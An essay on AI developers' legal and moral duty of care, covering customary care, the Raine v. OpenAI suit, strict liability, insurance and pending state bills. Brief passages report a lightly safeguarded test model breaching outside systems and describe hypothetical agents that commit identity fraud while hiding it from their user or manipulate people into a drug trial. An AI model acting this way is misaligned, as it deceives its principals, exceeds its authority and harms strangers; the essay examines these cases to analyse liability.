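In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma goes further and proposes that only licensed engineers build commercial AI products. They would have to show competence, follow mandatory technical and ethical standards, and risk losing their licences for poor work. In return, a standard of customary care would protect diligent engineers from juries that distrusted expert opinion. An engineer could hold a minority view that responsible experts supported, such as the view that generative AI should only quote identifiable sources word for word.

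Sharma reads Choi's academic work as sceptical about applying a professional standard to AI engineers, because the field is young and lacks agreed standards. Sharma sees these as reasons to create a profession, and expects the threat of malpractice suits to push engineers to develop the missing standards.

Sharma's proposal would protect careful engineers, but it doesn't reduce their duty to doing their best with any project their employer gives them. She thinks professionals must sometimes refuse to build a system, even if they could build it well. Her examples include software that claims to judge job applicants' personalities, which she says doesn't work, and face recognition for police who haven't been trained to use it properly.

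A professional standard also does not settle what the company owes. An engineer may do everything in her power but have no say over the release date, which her employer can postpone. Meeting her profession's standard would not show that the company was right to release the model.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

A California lawsuit may test some of these arguments. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. They make both allegations under strict liability and under negligence, so how careful OpenAI was matters directly to only some of their claims.

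OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown significant risk factors for several years before he used it. Gizmodo, relying on NBC News, reported that OpenAI also accused him of breaking its rules, including by using ChatGPT without parental permission and bypassing its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected in Insurance Journal (2025) that Raine had used the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act".

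OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, said that the company had safeguards for sensitive conversations and was still improving ChatGPT's ability to recognise distress. This resembles the view that a developer owes its best efforts with imperfect techniques. The reported defences instead concern what caused the death and how Raine used the product. A developer could win or lose on those points whether or not it had used the best techniques available.

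After the parents sued, OpenAI announced new controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts if it determines that a teenager may be in distress, according to Insurance Journal. If the company could have provided these controls earlier, it can't say that it had already done everything possible. But it may have needed time to develop them, and they might not have prevented this death.

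No court has yet weighed these arguments at a trial of the case. On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined *Raine* with eleven other suits against OpenAI. Matthew Raine had opposed this and OpenAI supported it. The order also paused the cases until a trial judge took over. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination said OpenAI had sold ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and guardrails.

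By July, about two dozen such suits were pending. Mike Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and that the judge had begun planning litigation that could last for years. One unsettled issue is whether product liability law applies at all. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, while a court in a similar case against Character.AI treated that company's chatbot as a product for product liability claims.

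### When a whole industry lags

If developers owe only what is customary, they can lower the standard by all being careless. Learned Hand dealt with this problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio reports had forecast the bad weather, but the tugs' masters didn't hear them because they had no working receivers. Most tug owners did not supply radios, so the owners of these tugs could say they had followed the custom of their trade.

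The court still found the tugs unseaworthy. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide for themselves what care is necessary. Choi accepts this for ordinary negligence in AI. A customary care standard would protect developers more because courts would judge them by their profession's own practice.

Sharma's account of medical AI during the COVID-19 pandemic shows the danger of basing the standard on what most developers do. Developers rushed out hundreds of tools for overburdened hospitals, sometimes within four weeks. One review that Sharma cites examined 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course and found none fit for clinical use. Many had basic errors in their training or testing. Such a standard would have excused errors that better engineers knew how to avoid.

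Supporters of the view can reply that they ask for the best available techniques, not just the usual ones. *The T.J. Hooper* then supports them. Radios existed and cost little, so the tug owners had done less than they could. Hand did not blame anybody for failing to invent the radio. The reply works, but it means giving up customary care as the test of what developers owe, at least when better techniques are available.

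Even then, someone has to say which techniques are the best. Choi points out that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledges in its AI risk framework that there is no consensus on how to measure risk reliably. Without agreed measurements, a developer can probably find an expert to call its techniques the best available, and an injured person can find another to disagree.

Choi does see some grounds for optimism. Commercial developers use fairly similar methods, and their community is small, so they may be able to agree on standards. Until they do, experts could at least list practices that nobody should use, as they have begun to do in cybersecurity. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts examine the safety features built into an AI system as evidence of how careful its makers were. That would help identify a developer that had left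 out an obvious safeguard, but it would be less useful for deciding whether a developer with all the usual safeguards had done enough.

### When a developer gains by not looking

Excusing developers for flaws they don't know about can give them a financial reason not to look. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw that would cause $500 million of harm. A $2 million test would reveal the flaw, and repairing it would cost another $20 million. Testing the model, and repairing it if necessary, would cost $4 million on average and prevent $50 million of expected harm. But if the developer is liable only for flaws it knows about, it can avoid both that cost and liability for the harm by not testing.

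*Feldman* and the EU directive largely avoid this problem by holding developers liable for dangers they could have discovered. If the test already exists, a developer that skips it can't claim the flaw was undiscoverable. The developer then faces $50 million of expected liability, so the test is well worth its cost.

The same problem arises when nobody has invented the test. A developer may then be able to show that the flaw was undiscoverable, even if the industry could have invented the test by spending more on research. The New Jersey court raised this concern in *Beshada*, and it is especially serious for AI because a few companies produce much of what is known about their models. Ramakrishnan stresses that society relies heavily on these developers to discover and understand the risks.

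Abolishing the defence would not fully solve this problem. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of tort liability in general discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A company may fear that its own research will become evidence against it. He therefore wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to check, before anyone is hurt, that developers are investigating properly.

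Choi also doubts that strict liability would always produce better safety techniques. It works well when the developer knows more than anyone else about how to prevent harm, because the developer must use that knowledge or pay damages. If the developer doesn't know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability only penalises the developer. But a penalty can still make a developer postpone a release or invest in research, and Choi accepts that people who think AI is not ready for the public have reason to prefer strict liability.

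Supporters of the view could include research in the duty. A developer would then have to use the best available techniques and make a serious effort to find better ones. This would remove much of the incentive to neglect research, but it would also make the duty harder to define, since nobody can say in advance how much research will be enough.

### The invented example

On this view, the developer in the earlier example would be wrong to release the system publicly with no safety techniques, because known techniques would have made the loss much less likely. Once the developer has used them all, it may release the system publicly, even though the yearly risk of 0.5% is still above the tolerable level. If the loss then occurred, it would be a misfortune, and the developer would have wronged nobody.

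The developer could have brought the risk within the tolerable level by restricting access. Supporters therefore have to explain why it has a duty to use every method of making the model safer but no duty to keep the model from people who might misuse it. They could say that restriction deprives too many people of the model's benefits. That is a good answer if the lost benefits outweigh the expected harm that restriction would prevent. If the expected harm is greater, then by the same reasoning the developer must restrict access.

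The developer also could not call the loss unforeseeable or rely on a defence for dangers nobody could have discovered, because it knew of a 0.5% risk before the release.

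## The view that the duty changes into other duties

A developer that cannot make a public release safe enough still decides who gets the model, what to tell them about it and how long they can keep it. People who think the duty changes say the developer must use these powers to provide the protection that its safety techniques can't.

A lorry driver whose brakes fail on a hill can't stop, so it is useless to tell him to. But he ought to steer away from the people queuing for a bus, sound his horn, and get help for anyone he hits. If he knew before he set out that the brakes were bad and that no mechanic could mend them, he ought not to have driven. The people in the queue have the same claim to protection throughout, but the ways he can protect them change.

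The main argument for the view is that a duty of care exists for the sake of the people who might be harmed, and their interest in avoiding harm is just as strong when a developer has no further safety techniques to use. If the duty did weaken, developers would owe people the least protection from the systems they were least able to control.

### The duties and what triggers them

The duties in the table are ordered roughly by how much of the original protection they preserve, from most to least. A developer may have several at once.

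| Duty | When it arises |
|---|---|
| Withhold | No form of release would bring the residual risk within the tolerable level |
| Restrict | A limited release would be tolerably safe but a public one would not |
| Warn | People will face a risk that they could reduce if they knew about it |
| Monitor and withdraw | The system is running and may behave in ways the developer did not foresee; withdrawal follows if the risk proves intolerable |
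| Report | The developer learns of a danger or an incident that outsiders could help to contain |
| Do research | The developer wants to build or release systems that it cannot yet make safe |
| Compensate | The system hurts someone |

Withholding and restricting come first because they keep people away from the danger. A warning protects only those who receive it and can act on it. It may help a user, but it does nothing for a stranger whose bank the user attacks. (Whether a warned user has accepted the risk is a separate matter.)

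Keeping a system from the public may not be enough to prevent harm. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards in July 2026. The test led to at least four breaches of outside systems, including one at the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. So a duty to withhold must sometimes cover risky tests too. The delay also shows that the duties to shut down and report an attack depend on monitoring, since a developer can't do either until it notices the attack.

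*Catastrophic Liability* takes its approach to this stage from cybersecurity, where software makers keep watching for weaknesses after release, disclose them in a coordinated way, and have a duty to patch them. An AI developer can do much the same with a model that runs on its own computers. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can keep a copy and the developer can't withdraw it, so it has to take that into account before publishing.

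In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the Blog of the APA, the AI consultant Alexandra Frye answers the objection that nothing triggers these duties if a developer could not foresee the harm. She uses the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance, where people know what they don't know, and opaque ignorance, where they can't imagine what they are missing. Developers know that their models fabricate answers and cope badly with situations unlike those in their training. Frye thinks this is enough to create duties to test, monitor and respond. For harms that were unforeseeable, she follows the business ethicist Daryl Koehn, who blames the company less but still requires it to repair the damage, communicate openly, compensate people fairly and make a repetition less likely.

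That leaves open whether a developer must compensate people when it has done nothing wrong. Porcaro thinks a risk nobody can fully remove is a good reason to make the developer pay regardless of fault.

### Why an unmet duty leaves other duties behind

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963) that it is surprisingly hard to state what people ought to do when they don't do what they ought. In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours, but he doesn't go. If he goes, he ought to tell them that he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them that he is coming.

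Let g mean that he goes and t mean that he tells them he is coming:

1. O(g)
2. O(g → t)
3. If not g, then O(not t)
4. Not g

In standard deontic logic, the first two statements entail O(t), that the man ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and the last two entail O(not t), that he ought not to tell them. These conclusions contradict each other, even though the story makes perfect sense.

A common solution is to judge the later duty by comparing only the courses of action in which the first duty is broken. The best courses open to the man are ones in which he goes, but among those in which he stays at home, the best are ones in which he doesn't tell his neighbours to expect him. Similarly, the best courses open to a developer with an unsafe model are ones in which it doesn't release the model, but if it does, the best remaining courses are ones in which it warns people. The duty to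 warn doesn't make the release permissible, so a developer that releases an unsafe model with a clear warning has met its duty to warn but broken its duty not to release the model.

Chisholm's man could have gone to help his neighbours, but a developer might really be unable to withhold a model that thieves have already copied. In that case, warning people and reporting the theft may be the best the developer can do, though it may be to blame for poor security.

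The conditional duty discussed earlier forbids a developer to release a model without making it safe, so a developer who withholds an unsafe model obeys it. Strictly, withholding is a substitute only for a simpler duty to make the model safe. People who accept either description of the duty can agree on what the developer must do.

The logic doesn't explain why a developer should warn people rather than give money to an unrelated charity. John Gardner's work does more to explain this. His *What is Tort Law For?* holds that tort law exists partly to prevent wrongs and partly to correct them. It also defends his "continuity thesis", on which part of the reason for correcting a wrong is to mitigate it. Psarras quotes a passage from one of Gardner's books which says that after a wrong, the reasons the wrongdoer failed to follow "are still awaiting conformity". The wrongdoer's new duty is to conform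 to them as well as is still possible.

Suppose you promised to drive your sister to the airport, and your car won't start. You made the promise so that she would catch her flight. That reason still holds, so you should pay for a taxi. Offering to drive her tomorrow would be closer to the wording of your promise, but she would miss her flight.

A developer's reason for making a model safe is to keep people from getting hurt. If it can't make the model safe, it has the same reason to keep the model away from people who would misuse it. Compensation comes last because it can only make up for an injury that has already happened.

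Gardner wrote about duties that follow a wrong, but a developer deciding about a release may not have wronged anybody yet. Some critics, including John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, object that the continuity thesis gives wrongdoing too small a role in explaining why people must make amends. That may be a fault in a theory of compensation, but it makes the thesis easier to apply before a release. If the reasons behind the original duty also create the new one, a developer can acquire the new duty without having done anything wrong.

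The duty to do research needs a different explanation, because research may not protect anyone from the current model. In his work on justice and poverty, the political philosopher Pablo Gilabert argues that people can have "dynamic" duties to expand what they are able to do. A poor state that can't provide medical care for everyone this year can still train nurses and build a working tax system. If it does neither, it can't keep citing its poverty as if it had no control over it.

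Similarly, a developer that lacks a reliable safety technique can pay people to look for one. Its duty to do so would be strongest if it keeps building more powerful models. A developer that gives up such models altogether endangers nobody with them, so any remaining duty to do safety research would have to rest on the good that safe models could do.

### Can a release itself be careless?

The legal version of this view faces a dispute over whether negligence law can require a developer to withhold a model. Economists of law distinguish how carefully people do something from whether, or how much, they do it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a lorry driver who takes a longer route to a shop because it is prettier. The extra miles slightly increase the danger to pedestrians, perhaps for too little benefit. But if he hits someone, a court will consider how carefully he drove, and almost certainly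 not whether the prettier route justified the extra risk.

Weil applies this point to AI in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a manuscript of July 2026 that Ramakrishnan quotes. He again argues that under negligence law, someone can be liable for carelessness in a dangerous activity but not for the decision to engage in it. Some AI failures, he writes, come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". A court can't name a precaution that the developer should have taken against them, so "negligence doctrine has no purchase". Weil offers this as a reason for strict liability.

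Ramakrishnan replies that the decision to release can be the careless act. If a developer releases a model despite a substantial residual risk, he finds it more natural to say that it released without enough care than that it released too much. He adds that the wording doesn't settle the legal question, because courts can find a defendant negligent for choosing an activity that nobody can carry on without unreasonable danger to others. He cites, among other authorities, the Pennsylvania drug case *Lance v. Wyeth* and a judge's remark about cricket in an English case.

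The remark comes from *Bolton v Stone*, a 1951 House of Lords decision. In 1947, a cricket ball hit Miss Stone as she stood in the road outside her house. The batsman had struck it almost 100 yards, over a fence whose top was about 17 feet above the pitch. Members of more than 30 years' standing called the hit altogether exceptional. According to the evidence, balls had reached the road about six times in several decades, so the club knew that it could happen.

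Miss Stone lost. The club was liable only if an injury was likely enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it, and the judges thought hers wasn't. Lord Porter said that a duty to guard against every conceivable injury would stop people from driving cars or flying aeroplanes. Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021) reports that the English High Court reaffirmed the decision in November 2020.

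Lord Reid agreed that the club was not negligent, but he said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". As Casebriefs summarises his test, a court considers how likely an injury is and how serious it would be, but not how difficult it would be to prevent. A club with a dangerous pitch therefore couldn't defend itself by proving that no fence was high enough.

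This is very close to what Ramakrishnan needs, but its authority is limited. Lord Reid was describing a cricket ground more dangerous than the one in the case, and an American court need not follow him. In a later case about an oil fire in Sydney Harbour, he also accepted that considerable expense can justify ignoring a small risk. It is therefore safest to read his refusal to count the difficulty of precautions as a rule about substantial risks.

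Ramakrishnan concedes that judges sometimes stop claims against a whole activity from reaching a jury. They may doubt that they are competent to judge the activity, or defer to legislators or social norms. He thinks such norms allow ordinary driving but don't allow a company to release a potentially dangerous AI system merely because its harmful behaviour would be hard to predict or prevent. He adds that juries usually hear a broad instruction about what a reasonably careful person would do, with no mention of economists' distinctions. He expects that a developer that defended a dangerous release by saying it couldn't reduce the risk would invite punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant.

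He also reports finding no case in which an AI developer answered a claim about a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour by pleading that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. In each case, the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions. In its answer in *Raine*, for example, OpenAI said it had tested its GPT-4o model thoroughly and built in safeguards.

This is evidence of what lawyers think will persuade a court, and they may be right. But many of the first suits involve chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, and the plaintiffs say that OpenAI cut its safety testing short. It would be strange to answer that complaint by arguing that nobody could have prevented the harm, so these cases are a poor test of Weil's argument. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers' lawyers will in fact argue that harm was impossible to foresee. It also warns against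 believing developers who claim to predict their models' benefits accurately but not their harms.

Ramakrishnan is more convincing than Weil about what negligence can mean, because reasonable care can include deciding not to go ahead. But his claims about what judges and juries will do are predictions, and no court has yet decided such a case against an AI developer. His reply also applies only to risks that the developer knew or should have known about. If a model caused a kind of harm that nobody had reason to suspect, Weil would still be right that negligence law could not cover it.

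### The cost of restricting access

In the earlier invented example, restricting access lowers the yearly risk of a $10 billion loss from 0.5% to 0.05%, which prevents an expected loss of $45 million a year. Hand's formula therefore requires restriction if it costs $30 million a year but not if it costs $60 million, whereas a fixed tolerable level of 0.1% requires it at either cost. Hand's formula would justify spending $60 million only if the loss were valued at more than about $13.3 billion ($60 million divided by 0.45%).

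The view has two versions. In the first, the developer must adopt a substitute duty only if it is worth its cost. In the second, which is closer to Lord Reid's test, the developer must keep the risk below a limit even if that is expensive. Only the second fully supports the claim that people keep the same protection when safety techniques are no longer enough.

The two versions differ less when nobody can verify that the techniques worked. Suppose there is some chance that they failed unnoticed, which would leave the risk of a public release at 2%, and that restricting the release removes nine tenths of the risk whether or not they failed. The next table shows the results, assuming that the benefits lost by giving up even the restricted release would exceed the expected loss prevented.

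| Chance that the techniques failed | Expected loss that restriction prevents | Average yearly risk if restricted | Hand's formula, cost $30 million | Hand's formula, cost $60 million | Fixed level of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $45 million | 0.05% | Restrict | Release publicly | Restrict |
| 20% | $72 million | 0.08% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| 40% | $99 million | 0.11% | Restrict | Restrict | Withhold |

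If restriction costs $60 million, Hand's formula requires it once the chance of failure passes about 11%. Once that chance passes a third, the risk from even a restricted release exceeds the fixed level, and the developer must withhold the model until it has better evidence. On either version, doubt about the techniques is a reason to restrict more.

### Lives and benefits lost by withholding

A developer that withholds a model also withholds whatever good it would do. Ramakrishnan gives an example in which withholding a model could make people less safe. If many available models can already carry out destructive cyberattacks, publishing another may help a few attackers but help defenders more. He stresses that nobody yet knows how AI will affect the balance between attack and defence.

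Supporters of the view have a good answer to this example. The substitute duties exist to protect people, so if a release would reduce the total danger, the reason for withholding it disappears. A developer can also preserve much of the benefit by giving a hacking model to defenders first, then widening access when others have caught up.

The objection is harder to answer when the benefits are of another kind. A model that speeds up cancer research does nothing to protect the people it puts at risk of a cyberattack. Supporters of a fixed level can say that a company has a stronger duty not to injure strangers than to supply them with a useful product, and most people would agree. But if the model would save many thousands of lives and exceed the tolerable level of risk only slightly, it is hard to believe that the developer must withhold it. Supporters should probably allow exceptions for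 very large benefits, even though this brings back some of the weighing that the fixed level was meant to avoid.

### Who sets the tolerable level?

Nobody has set a tolerable level of risk for AI models, so a developer can choose one that its own model already meets.

Regulators have found it easier to set thresholds for things they can measure. *Catastrophic Liability* describes how the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That threshold is a clear trigger for extra duties, but it doesn't define how much danger is acceptable.

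Ramakrishnan finds it similarly hard to decide which abilities count as abnormally dangerous. One model can attack power stations or water supplies almost unaided, another can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and a third can find them only in simple code. He doubts that any natural line separates them, but he is sure that releasing the first requires more caution and a stronger justification.

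Developers can often act on such comparisons without an exact limit. In the invented example, any limit from 0.05% up to just under 0.5% would allow the restricted release but not the public one. Two people whose limits differ almost tenfold could therefore agree that the developer should restrict access. The lack of an agreed limit matters most when a release's risk is close to the limits people propose, or when nobody can estimate the risk to within a factor of ten. Estimates that uncertain may be common with AI, and agreeing on a limit would not improve them.

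### When the duties become paperwork

A company can write warnings that nobody reads, keep monitoring logs that nobody checks, and file reports that change nothing. *Catastrophic Liability* draws a lesson from the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. The researchers Juraku and Sugawara found that Japan's earlier system for governing nuclear power had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious safety problems persisted even as people followed the formal procedures.

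As part of its remedy, *Catastrophic Liability* proposes that developers record how they dealt with emerging risks and why they accepted particular trade-offs, so that outsiders can check. It cites research among judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field suggesting that thorough records can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. This would encourage developers to keep records, but it would also reward a company whose record-keeping was better than its safety practices.

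Gardner's account of legal rules suggests a test for such duties. Lane markings at the mouth of a tunnel can change what counts as dangerous driving, but only if following them helps drivers avoid danger. If the markings are so confusing that they cause accidents, ignoring them doesn't by itself make someone's driving dangerous. Likewise, a duty to monitor a model is a proper substitute for a duty to make it safe only if the monitoring protects people. A developer can ensure this by deciding before release which findings would lead it to withdraw the model, and by giving someone outside the sales department the power to withdraw it.

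## The view that the duty stands in full

Suppose a developer uses every known technique, restricts access, monitors its system and gives someone the power to withdraw it, and the system still injures a stranger. People who think the duty stands in full say that the developer owed her safety, failed to provide it and must now compensate her. They see the fact that nobody could have done better as a reason not to blame the developer, but they say it does not change what the developer owed or has to pay.

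### The hay-rick and the learner driver

Courts have long refused to lower the standard of care for people who find it hard to meet. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a hay-rick near his neighbour's cottages, though stacked hay can heat up until it catches fire. H2O's online casebook entry, *Vaughan v. Menlove*, recounts that the neighbour warned Menlove of this and that he answered "he would chance it". The rick caught fire and the cottages burned. Menlove's lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement and should not suffer for having been born without better judgement. The court still held him to the standard of a prudent man. Chief Justice Tindal said that a standard based on each person's own judgement would vary as much as the length of each person's foot.

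In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), Mrs Weston, on her third driving lesson, didn't straighten the wheel after a turn and hit a lamp post, breaking the kneecap of the friend teaching her, Mr Nettleship. England's Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a skilled and experienced driver, though it halved the damages because Nettleship had shared control of the car. Lord Denning said that a learner's "incompetent best is not good enough". He added that she was not morally at fault, and that the loss should fall on her partly because she had insurance. Like this view, he treated whether someone is to blame as a separate question from what they owe.

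But Menlove and Mrs Weston both fell short of what ordinary people manage every day. A developer with no technique for removing a dangerous tendency is in a different position, because even the most skilled developer has none. A court that compares it with a reasonable developer may find that it did as well as anyone could. These cases therefore show only that a person's own shortcomings don't reduce what that person owes. By that reasoning, a small developer doesn't owe less because it can't afford its rivals' safety staff, but the cases don't settle what a developer owes when the whole field lacks the technique.

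### A duty to deliver the result

French law goes further. It distinguishes an obligation of means, which is a duty to try, from an obligation of result, which is a duty to succeed. Doctors usually have an obligation of means. Since 1911, French courts have held that carriers have an obligation of result to bring their passengers to their destination unharmed. A party that doesn't deliver the result has to pay unless it was prevented by *force majeure*, an event outside its control that it could not reasonably have foreseen when it made the contract and could not have avoided by suitable measures.

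In April 1995, France's highest civil court applied this rule to transfusion centres that had supplied blood infected with HIV. The court held that a defect inside the blood was not an outside cause, even if nobody could have detected it, so it did not excuse the centres. A hidden tendency in an AI model is likewise inside the thing the developer supplies. A developer with an obligation of result could not defend itself by pointing to the limits of its tests. (France later adopted the state-of-the-art defence for products in general, but not for products taken from the human body.)

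However, obligations of result mostly come from contracts. Many of the people an AI system might hurt have no contract with its developer, and the contracts of those who do may promise only effort. The French cases show that a legal system can hold someone to a result that nobody could guarantee, but not why it would be fair to hold AI developers to one.

### Honoré on luck

In *Responsibility and Luck*, Tony Honoré (1988) tried to explain why it can be fair to hold people responsible for outcomes that depend on luck. He compared acting to betting on how things will turn out. If they turn out well, we keep the profit and the credit, even when we were just lucky. For example, a café owner keeps the extra takings when a railway station opens on the street. Honoré thought people who keep their winnings must also accept their losses. He considered this arrangement fair if it applies to everyone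 alike and most people gain more from it than they lose.

Honoré did not think that this alone justified making someone pay in court. The law needs a further reason, and he thought that either fault or the special danger of an activity could supply it.

The argument applies fairly well to AI developers. If a model unexpectedly discovers a drug, its developer will take the revenue and the praise, even though nobody at the company foresaw the discovery or can fully explain it. It would be odd for the same company to say that no one is responsible for an unexpected cyberattack by the model.

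The usual objection is that Honoré would punish people for what they can't help. A naturally clumsy person loses more of these bets and can't stop making them, since nobody can live without acting. Honoré accepted part of this objection. He held people responsible for outcomes only if they had a basic capacity to choose and act successfully, and he knew that the objective standard was hard on those who fell a little short of it.

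A developer has a weaker complaint than the clumsy person because it chose to build a powerful model, can buy some insurance, and can stop. Compensation is also not a punishment, because a court can order it without condemning anybody, though it may still hurt employees if it bankrupts the company.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

American law comes closest to Honoré's position in its treatment of abnormally dangerous activities. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US tort law, classes an activity as abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Anyone who carries on such an activity has to pay when it causes the kind of harm that makes it dangerous.

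Gabriel Weil wants courts or legislatures to apply this rule to the most advanced AI models, mainly because known best practices may not be good enough. He imagines that OpenAI does all the standard training and testing before it releases a model, and that someone then bypasses the safeguards and uses the model for a huge internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably escape liability for negligence, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. If OpenAI had to pay regardless, it would have a reason to wait until better safeguards existed.

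In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil adds that strangers need this protection most. A user who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another, but a stranger whose identity an AI system has stolen has no business to take elsewhere. He also thinks liability can work while experts still disagree about the danger. A regulator has to decide how large a risk is before it can write sensible rules, whereas a developer under strict liability pays more only if more people get hurt.

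Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to steal people's identities with fraudulent emails and hides this from the user. The victims may be unable to name any precaution that the developer should have taken. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to cover such cases. The bill would make the developer liable when victims show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

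In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Renee Henson (2024) also argues for strict liability, because AI's creators admit they don't know what their technology can do.

Some precedents would make it awkward for judges to follow Weil. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. Gun sellers, for example, have escaped it because the danger comes from misusing the gun, not from selling it. The activity must also be uncommon, and building models with dangerous abilities becomes harder to call uncommon as more companies learn to do it. Developers could therefore escape strict liability just as the danger spread. Legislatures could remove both obstacles by statute.

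In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Kevin Frazier argues that it is too early to rely heavily on tort law, because norms for AI are still forming and judges without technical expertise could shape its development in unintended ways. His point about expertise seems to me a stronger objection to negligence than to strict liability. In a negligence case, the court has to decide which safety measures were reasonable. Under strict liability, it must still work out what caused the injury, which can be difficult, but it can leave the choice of safety measures to the developer.

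Ramakrishnan defends the negligence standard but would make negligence easier to prove. If a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to kill himself, he would let the jury infer that the developer was careless, or even make the developer prove that it wasn't. Many victims would then do as well as under strict liability. But this view concerns developers that took reasonable care, and a developer that proved it had done so would still owe nothing.

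### New Jersey's bill and California's statute

New Jersey legislators are considering a rule very close to this view. Assembly Bill A5607, introduced on 5 October 2026, would class AI chatbots as products and give their providers a "duty to ensure" that using a chatbot does not injure the user. According to National Law Review, a provider would be liable for any such injury even if it had taken all reasonable care in designing and distributing the chatbot. The bill does not expressly address whether an injured person would still have to prove a defect, or whether manufacturers with no feasible safer design would keep their protection under the state's 1987 statute. If neither the defect requirement nor that protection applied, a lack of safety techniques would be no defence.

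*New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Assembly's public safety committee approved the bill 5–1–1 on 19 October, and that it was still before the Appropriations Committee on 17 November. To become law, it would then have to pass both chambers and go to the governor.

The liability provision protects only users. If someone used a chatbot to plan how to break into a stranger's bank account, the stranger could not rely on the provision. The bill therefore gives the most protection to people who chose to use the product, while Weil's proposal for Rhode Island is meant to protect people who never used it.

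A second New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct but, as Giella notes, would give a defence to companies that made reasonable efforts. Both bills were in committee in November, so the legislature was considering one bill that required companies to succeed and another that required them only to make reasonable efforts.

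California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is narrower than either. It only bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. The statute does not itself make a careful developer liable.

### Damage too large to pay for

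A developer can't pay more than it has, which limits what strict liability can achieve. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, and the other carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage but earns more if all goes well.

Suppose the developer has $800 billion and the more dangerous release would earn it an extra $1 billion. Society's expected loss is $10 billion from the safer release and $50 billion from the more dangerous one. Under strict liability, either catastrophe would cost the developer everything it has, so its own expected loss is $8 billion with either release. It will choose the more dangerous release to earn the extra $1 billion.

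Under a negligence rule, the developer might choose differently. Suppose a jury would certainly find it negligent if it chose the riskier release, but would be as likely as not to clear it if it chose the safer one. The safer release then cuts its expected liability from $8 billion to $4 billion, which saves more than the extra profit from the riskier one. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that good safety practice might save the firm from ruin, which they couldn't argue if the firm had to pay regardless.

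This is a serious objection to relying on strict liability as a deterrent, but it doesn't show that the developer owes less. In Bassford's example, Ron still owed the bank after the mugger took his money. A company that could never pay for the damage it might do seems to have an extra reason not to risk causing that damage.

Weil's answers are insurance and punitive damages. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. If an insurer covered the whole loss at a fair price, the policy would cost $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the other, giving the developer a strong reason to choose the safer one. But no insurer has $5 trillion. An insurer that covered losses only up to $500 billion would pay the same amount in either catastrophe and would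 charge the same premium for both releases.

An insurer can also inspect its customer and refuse cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes insurers that have audited their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others that have set premiums too low to win business or encouraged box-ticking. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, wants the law to require developers to carry insurance only for catastrophic risks. The requirement would encourage developers to set up a specialised insurer, perhaps one they owned jointly, and would not let a developer rely on an insurer that it alone owned.

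Punitive damages would apply earlier, when a system does limited harm that could easily have been catastrophic. Weil describes an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it can't recruit enough people honestly, manipulates others into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects. He would make the responsible company pay for their injuries and for the uninsurable risk that the incident revealed.

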